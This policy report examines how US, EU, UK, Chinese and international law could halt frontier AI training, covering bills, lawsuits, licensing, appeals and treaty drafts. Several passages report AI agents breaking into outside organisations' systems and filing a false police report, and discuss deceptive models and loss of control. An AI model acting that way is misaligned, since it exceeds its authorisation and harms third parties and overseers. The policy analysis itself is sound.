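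New York's RAISE Act imposes no duties until 1 January 2027, when it will require large developers to have similar safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban. The original bill wouldn't have let officials stop training either.

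The federal government may also try to limit what states can do. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and members of both parties have drafted a bill to temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### Could a judge order a halt?

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to stop the development of the most advanced AI models. Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued most of the same companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

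The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They name five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They want an injunction, a court order that companies must obey or risk punishment for contempt.

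Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from AI companies. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. To show that harm has already begun, it lists cases in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems or sent police a false report.

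To grant the injunction they want, a judge would have to accept several points:

1. **The nonprofits have lost money or property because of the companies' conduct.** Fear of a future disaster is not enough. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its own resources to counter a threat to its mission, which probably helps them.
2. **The conduct is unlawful or unfair.** To prove the first, the nonprofits need another law that the companies have broken. Computer crime laws might cover the break-ins, although nobody appears to have told the agents to attack those targets. No law prohibits the training itself. To decide whether it is unfair, a judge could weigh its harm against its usefulness.
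3. **Only a broad order would prevent the harm.** The companies could propose something narrower, such as cutting their agents off from the internet, as OpenAI did in October.
4. **A court should decide the question at all.** California judges can decline cases under this law that would require them to set complex economic policy, and the companies can argue that the legislature chose reporting duties over a ban when it passed SB 53.

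The second and fourth points are the hardest. The executives' warnings are good evidence that the danger is serious, but taking a serious risk isn't automatically illegal. The nonprofits have a stronger case for an order addressing the kinds of break-in that have already happened than for a freeze on all frontier development.

Officials could use the same law. California's attorney general can sue under it without having lost money, which removes the first obstacle. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within about a day, so a lawsuit is one of the few American options that could stop a specific run that quickly, if the attorney general had convincing evidence about it. A judge would be more likely to stop one dangerous run for two weeks than to stop a whole industry indefinitely.

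### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

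These powers mainly concern models on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption puts companies' internal testing outside the Commission's authority. The same reasoning would apply to training an unreleased model.

The Commission has some grounds for claiming authority over a model that is still in training. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and it may learn this before training ends. The research exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that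 it doesn't cover an agent that reaches live websites. The Commission's case is strongest for further training of a model that Europeans already use, and weakest for a new model that no one outside the company has used.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. Such investigations would probably take months. If the run were in France, the Commission could demand information about it within a day but would have no clear power to stop it. If the run were in the United States, the Commission could threaten the developer's European sales.

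### The United Kingdom and China

Britain has no general AI law, but its government has an emergency power that fits the test case better than anything in federal American law. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. They can act before the emergency begins if it is about to occur. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow officials to take property, and they can take effect the same day.

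Ministers would have to show that the regulations were necessary, proportionate and urgent, and that existing law might not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Breaking them carries at most three months in prison or a fine. A developer could challenge them in court, where the government would have to produce evidence of the danger. No government has used this power, even during the pandemic, so nobody knows how willingly judges would accept a forecast about an unfinished model. Britain's National Security and Investment Act is less useful here because it applies to deals, which ministers can block or unwind if they threaten national security, rather than to training a model.

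China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend services offered to the public. They exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so on paper Chinese AI law has much the same gap as the European Act.

In practice, Chinese officials have other ways to stop a company. In November 2020, the authorities halted the record share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators. A developer told to stop training would have little hope of overturning the instruction in court. The government could therefore probably stop a specific training run within a day, without a law written for the purpose, if it knew about the run and wanted it stopped.

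## What would a law written for halts require?

American officials would have a firmer basis for a halt if Congress passed a law specifically about training. Such a law could ban certain systems, require developers to get a licence before they train, or let officials stop a run when a trigger is met. These options differ mainly in who has to prove what, which matters a great deal when nobody can yet say how dangerous a model is.

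| | Standing ban | Licence before training | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | Prosecutors prove that a system has a banned trait | The developer shows that its plans are safe enough | Officials show that the trigger has been met |
| When does the duty begin? | When the law takes effect | Before training starts | When officials issue the order |
| How can a mistaken halt end? | A court clears the developer, or Congress changes the law | The developer appeals or applies again | The developer wins a quick appeal, or the order expires |

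### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced this bill on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system that would follow the pause.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

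The ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) report that the six listed traits include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
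- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The law would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits it covers, including for use inside a company. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

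The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release.

Only the government, not the developer, could meet this restart condition. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and senators could prolong it by refusing to confirm anyone. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because Republican senators objected to how the agency was set up. A deadline for the rules, with a fallback if the department missed it, would reduce this risk.

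Sanders had proposed an even stricter restart condition in March, in a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it. Developers could keep training in their existing data centres. The moratorium would limit the overhang of new chips, which a halt on training alone would not do.

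### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Today's models would probably meet the definition if courts read it literally. Reason points out that the sponsors said these models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A prosecutor could use that figure as evidence of the second trait.

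The ban on precursor traits appears to have no compute threshold, so it could reach far beyond frontier developers. Much smaller models can deceive people, and anyone who downloads one possesses it. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, and a developer could hardly claim ignorance after the sponsors had said publicly that current models have these traits.

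A developer might also commit the offence before it could know that it had, because tests need a partly trained model. A workable ban would give developers time to report the offending model, secure its weights and shut it down without being prosecuted.

Casar has replied to some of the criticism, saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that companies in other industries don't set safety rules by their own tolerance for risk. His reply addresses the fear that all AI work would stop, but not the objection about precursor traits. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. But when asked how it would work, he pointed back to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

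The sponsors also present the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous, and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up those pledges. That claim overlooks OpenAI's pause a few weeks earlier.

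Some people who worry about AI want less than the bill demands. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a new agency and accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes a permanent ban that only the United States adopts. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to enact it.

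### A licence before training

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to satisfy a regulator before the run starts. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the developer can only offer indirect evidence, such as its security arrangements, tests of its previous model and a forecast of the new one's capabilities. Regulators would therefore be judging the company as much as the model, which favours developers with a track record.

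The law also has to say what happens if the regulator does nothing. In the United States, a company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration to test a new drug on people may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The agency must explain the hold and respond within 30 days once the company has addressed every problem it raised. Under a similar AI law, an understaffed regulator might let a dangerous run through, but if training required written approval, the same regulator's delays could halt the industry unintentionally.

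In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test the most advanced AI models. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and developers that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The minimum fine would be about a fifth of the daily cost of renting the example cluster. The department could demand code, training data and weights, but developers would not need its permission to start training.

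Amodei's first proposal also did not restrict training. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he used the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei added that tougher rules might be necessary if models came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

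The FAA goes further than he did. A manufacturer can build a prototype without the agency's permission but needs a special certificate to fly it, even on a test flight with no passengers. If running a model inside a company is like a test flight, the aviation approach would also have covered OpenAI's internal test in July, in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

### California's shutdown requirement

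California nearly enacted a law requiring AI developers to be able to halt training. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Before starting training, a developer would have needed the means to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have needed a written safety protocol explaining when it would carry out a shutdown.

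The developer would therefore have written the conditions that triggered a halt. The attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction, or for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $139 million run in the earlier example, the maximum penalties would have been $13.9 million and $41.7 million. If chip prices had halved, the same run would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the law.

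Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. The first objection is a fair criticism of any compute threshold. The second is a weaker argument against the shutdown requirement, since a model can escape its developer's control before anyone has chosen a use for it. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires no shutdown mechanism.

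### Blocking a run and slowing the next one

In November, Amodei set out what he called an early outline of legislation, which would cover more than the release of models. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, including training already under way.

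To turn the outline into a bill, Congress would have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk. A capability threshold would allow quick decisions if officials chose the tests in advance. They might require a halt when a partly trained model completes a certain kind of cyberattack without help. Officials would have to prove only that the model had crossed the threshold, and the developer could then argue that its safeguards were strong enough to continue. After the incidents of 2026, a law would also need a trigger for models that do something dangerous without crossing the threshold on any test.

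The speed limit, Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, doesn't require anyone to prove that the new model is dangerous, and an unnecessary wait ends by itself. But the wait ends even if the model still looks dangerous, so officials would also need the power to block training. Developers might avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait.

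### How the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded

The US Federal Aviation Administration has the power to ground planes, but it hesitated to use it after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. It told pilots how to respond if the plane's automatic system pushed the nose down, but let the planes keep flying. In December its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

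A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its other MAX aircraft that day. China's regulator grounded the model on 11 March and the European Union's on 12 March, while the FAA insisted that it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. It knew the plane best but was one of the last regulators to act, because it wanted proof of a common cause while others thought two similar crashes were enough.

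The American grounding lasted 20 months. Before flights could resume, Boeing had to rewrite the software so that it no longer relied on a single sensor and pilots could always override it. Airlines had to change some wiring, retrain pilots in simulators and test-fly each plane without passengers. Europe kept its grounding in place until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the model again until January 2023.

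These restart conditions were clear because investigators had found the fault. OpenAI could set a similar condition in September 2026 for the gap in its network, but nobody knows how to check a model's aims as reliably as engineers can check a sensor. Officials who demanded equally firm proof of a model's safety might have to keep a halt in place for many years.

Boeing also kept building the MAX for ten months after the grounding and had about 400 undelivered planes by the time it stopped. An order that blocks only the release of AI models could lead to a similar backlog, except that a company can use its unreleased models to build better ones.

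The FAA has also imposed something like a speed limit. After a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 planes the next day and let them fly again about three weeks later, once airlines had inspected them. But it barred Boeing from raising production above 38 planes a month until October 2025, when the agency was satisfied with the company's quality controls. Officials could similarly limit AI training after a halt instead of lifting every restriction at once.

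### Who should write the rules?

Before the crashes, the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the MAX. Karpf fears a similar arrangement in AI. He notes that supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it, and he compares evaluators who work inside AI companies without that legal backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. If companies pay evaluators far less than their own engineers, the best evaluators may leave for jobs at the companies they check, but equal pay may weaken their independence.

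Karpf also charges, more broadly, that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its rivals to adopt practices it already follows. The suspicion has some precedent. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, and the legislature then dropped a planned state agency and most of the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Amodei later wrote that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed even the revised bill.

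The charge fits the November outline less well. The legal waiting period would be at least four times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. These provisions could cost Anthropic a lot of money. Mowshowitz supports both but considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so he would want the law to require more than the best company already does.

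Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that few people outside Anthropic have welcomed the outline. A legislature still has to consult companies, because they know most about how training works. It can limit their influence by publishing their advice, paying evaluators from a government levy, and giving the final decision on a halt to officials who cannot take a job with a developer for some years afterwards.

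### Appeals and orders that expire

Officials who act within hours will sometimes be wrong. At the example cluster's rental price, a mistaken halt costs about $24 million over five days and $288 million over 60. Mistakenly letting a run continue may be impossible to reverse. A law can allow for both kinds of error by accepting limited evidence for a short halt order and requiring more for a longer one.

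The federal law on surface coal mining offers a model. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public must order the work to stop immediately. The order lapses after 30 days unless officials hold a hearing near the mine. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld this system, ruling that in an emergency the government may act before giving the owner a hearing.

Aviation law allows even faster appeals. When the FAA suspends a company's certificate in an emergency, the company has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

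An AI law could combine these rules. A senior official could stop a training run for 14 days on reasonable grounds, and an independent panel with its own technical staff would review the order within five days. To extend the order, officials would have to show the panel that the danger probably remained. The developer would need to see the evidence against it or, if that evidence was secret, have a lawyer with security clearance see it. The law should also forbid officials from reissuing an expired order on the same facts, since repeated 14-day orders could otherwise become a permanent ban.

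### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A temporary halt would probably not count as taking property. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines it considered inessential to close, to free their workers and equipment for the war effort. The mines stayed closed for nearly three years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

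In 2002 the Court also held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. Judges should weigh how much owners lost, what they could reasonably have expected and what the government was trying to do. But the Court suggested they be especially sceptical of moratoria lasting more than a year. An AI developer's claim would be weaker if it could still earn money by using its chips to serve customers. A company whose chief executive had asked for such a law would also struggle to argue it could not have expected one.

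The government would have to pay if it seized the chips for its own use. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that growers had to hand over under a federal programme. It is less clear whether the government would have to pay for model weights that officials ordered a company to destroy, as the Sanders and Casar bill proposes for superintelligence. Courts have long let governments destroy dangerous property without paying for it, including diseased trees that threatened nearby orchards. Officials would find it harder to rely on those cases if the model later proved harmless.

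Congress could promise compensation even where the Constitution doesn't require it, for example when the review panel finds that officials had no reasonable grounds for an order. Without such a promise, a developer that won its appeal could resume training but would probably recover nothing for the lost time, because federal law generally bars damages claims over officials' policy judgments.

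## What would a halt across countries require?

A national law binds only developers within that government's jurisdiction. If Congress halted frontier training, American companies would have to stop, and so would foreign companies that rent chips in American data centres. A Chinese company training on its own chips in China could continue.

### Would an American halt hand the lead to China?

Opponents of an American halt argue that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up and then pull ahead. An authoritarian government would then have the most capable models first and could use them for cyberattacks or weapons design. The halt also wouldn't remove the danger that someone loses control of a model, because training would continue where American courts and inspectors have no power.

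How soon this could happen depends on the size of the American lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December and found that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither estimate includes unreleased models, so the real lead could be longer or shorter.

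*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is right, the talks with China that Lifland wants to hold during an American pause could last only a few months.

However, catching up is easier than overtaking. During a halt, Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from, so once they caught up, they would have to make advances themselves. That would probably slow them down but not stop them.

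American export controls could extend the lead, because advanced chips come from very few suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But the researchers also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China. Even the lower figure equals the number of chips in the earlier example, and Chinese companies also make their own. Export controls can therefore slow Chinese developers during an American halt but can't stop them.

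China's leaders may want limits for their own reasons, since a model that nobody controls would threaten the Communist Party as well as the US government. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative included the same demand in 2023. In May 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries needed to work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University called the long-term prospects for such cooperation promising.

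None of these statements proposes a halt. In September the Chinese government described talks with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive groups of countries that keep others from developing AI. Chinese officials seem to want control mainly so that development can proceed safely. That suggests they would discuss limits, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a halt.

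Much of the disagreement arises because people mainly fear different dangers. People who mainly fear Chinese power have reason to reject any halt that China doesn't join. Others think nobody could control the next few generations of models, so they see no benefit in an American lead in building them, but they would still want China to stop too. A joint halt could satisfy both groups if each country could rely on the other to keep to it.

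### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The closest precedent for an unverified halt between rivals is the moratorium on nuclear tests. On 31 March 1958, having just finished a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries went ahead with their planned tests, so the Soviet Union resumed its own that autumn.

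Meanwhile, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 160 to 170 land stations could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty were due to begin, and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower kept to the halt anyway, and none of the three countries exploded another bomb for almost 34 months.

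The governments that halted nuclear testing had not signed an agreement. Each had announced that it would stop if the others did, and there were no inspections. Each side could detect explosions in the air from far away, but small underground ones could be mistaken for earthquakes. It was also unclear which experiments the halt covered. American weapons scientists carried out dozens with a tiny nuclear yield, which their government did not count as tests.

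The moratorium weakened before it ended. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had never agreed to stop, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. By early November it had set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

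The nuclear test moratorium ended because one government openly decided to resume testing, not because of secret tests. The halt covered explosions but not preparations, so that government could have its bombs ready. In March 1962 President Kennedy said the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". A halt on large AI training runs would have the same weakness, because a state could install chips, prepare data and design its next model while complying with the halt, then start training on the day it left.

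A treaty replaced the moratorium in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside its borders. Underground tests remained legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. France and China did not sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers continued to develop weapons through underground tests for decades.

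AI training is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one, because a data centre that is training a model can look just like one that is serving customers. A treaty limited to activity that states can see from outside would therefore fail to cover most of the training a halt is meant to stop.

### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the full text of a treaty for governments that do not trust each other. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

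The draft's limits on training depend on the amount of computation:

| Training run | Rule | Time for the example cluster to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | About 4 minutes |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing | About 7 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | – |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | About 42 minutes |

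These limits are far below the computation used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the main limit. People could keep using those models, but training another like them would require a special exemption, which the draft allows for safe uses such as medical technology.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the host government has declared to the other members. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before chips moved. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models.

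The cluster limit supports the training limit, because sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten such clusters working together could do it in about ten weeks, so the draft counts chips linked for the same job as one cluster.

Members would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This is practical because there are few suppliers. Finding chips already in use, especially smuggled ones, is harder. Inspectors would then have to check what each registered cluster was doing.

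### Restrictions on research

Limits on computation alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the computation needed to match a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fall below the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Governments would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular uses, such as finding new drugs, could continue.

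This part of the draft is the hardest to reconcile with a free society. It has a precedent in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

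AI research would also be harder to contain because so much of it is already public. Scher and colleagues think governments could track the people who matter most, since the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and one of them might discover an important new method using little equipment.

Another part of the draft is out of date. It lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. A year later, AI systems were doing a substantial share of Anthropic's research. A country could obey every limit on training and still use its existing models to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can automate much of its own development, an agreement must control the use of models as well as their training, which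 they expect to require more invasive monitoring.

### Enforcement and countries outside the agreement

Members would not supply AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same supervision as everyone else. Scher and colleagues intend this partly as a reason to join, because only members could own large clusters without risking a response from the other members.

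The draft sets out steps for dealing with a suspected violation:

1. A member raises its concern. The accused country must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can order an inspection. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions.
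3. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the United Nations Security Council.
4. As a last resort, a member can sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat is gone.

The Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. This would make the agreement's institutions weakest against the two countries that matter most. A member can take the fourth step without the Council's permission, and the others promise in advance not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate. China and the United States, both nuclear powers, would be unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on their own data centres.

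Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such an agreement and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They suggest reaching the agreement in stages. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and would start research on verification. They would then open secure channels, report to each other each year on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. After that they would negotiate the limits and test the checks on each other before the full agreement took effect. In the remaining stages, researchers would work out how to make superintelligence safe before anyone built it.

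### A treaty with a trigger, and PauseAI's proposal

A less demanding treaty would let training continue until a defined danger appeared. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes audits for models above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would have the authority to pause development if the risks became unacceptable.

PauseAI (2024) wants training to stop immediately. Under its proposal, every member of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would approve large training runs and the release of new models.

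| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does training stop? | When the agreement takes effect | When safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable | When the treaty takes effect |
| What is the limit? | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training | A compute threshold for audits | 10^25 FLOP, a trillion parameters (weights) or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's |
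| When can training resume? | After years of success in alignment research, with other safeguards in place | When the risks are acceptable again | When someone can guarantee safety and democratic control |

PauseAI's compute limit is ten times higher than the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but its capability limit may be stricter. Developers can now exceed GPT-4's abilities with much less computation than its makers used in 2022, so the capability limit would cover many ordinary models. Requiring every country to sign would also risk delay. If each of the 193 UN members were 99% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance of all of them signing would be about 14%. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could promise to follow the agreement without joining, as it does with the Nuclear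 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A trigger makes a treaty easier to sign, because a government that thinks the danger is remote expects to give up little. The difficulty comes later, when officials have to agree that the danger has arrived just as they have the most to lose from a halt. Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a trigger because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and stopping afterwards may be too late. Chips would also spread while governments waited. If governments began their 120-day search for chips only after the trigger, the example cluster could complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP before the search ended.

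Governments could reduce this problem by registering chips now and leaving only the halt for later. They could also make the halt start automatically. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had such a rule, known as snapback. If one of the parties complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

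An AI treaty could let one member's warning start a halt that continues unless the other members agree to end it. No single member could then veto a halt, but a country that was behind in AI development could raise a false alarm to stop the leader. Limiting the first halt to a short period would make this less tempting.

### Could states deter each other by threatening sabotage?

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state would expect such an attempt to succeed. The rivals could begin with spying and hidden interference in training runs, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks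 and colleagues think rival states are already in roughly this position, and want them to make the threats clearer and build data centres away from cities.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage does not require states to trust each other or reach an agreement, and large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. A credible threat might also persuade governments that a treaty was the better option. But deterrence works only if states can recognise a dangerous project in time. They can count chips and measure electricity use, though neither would reveal a better algorithm.

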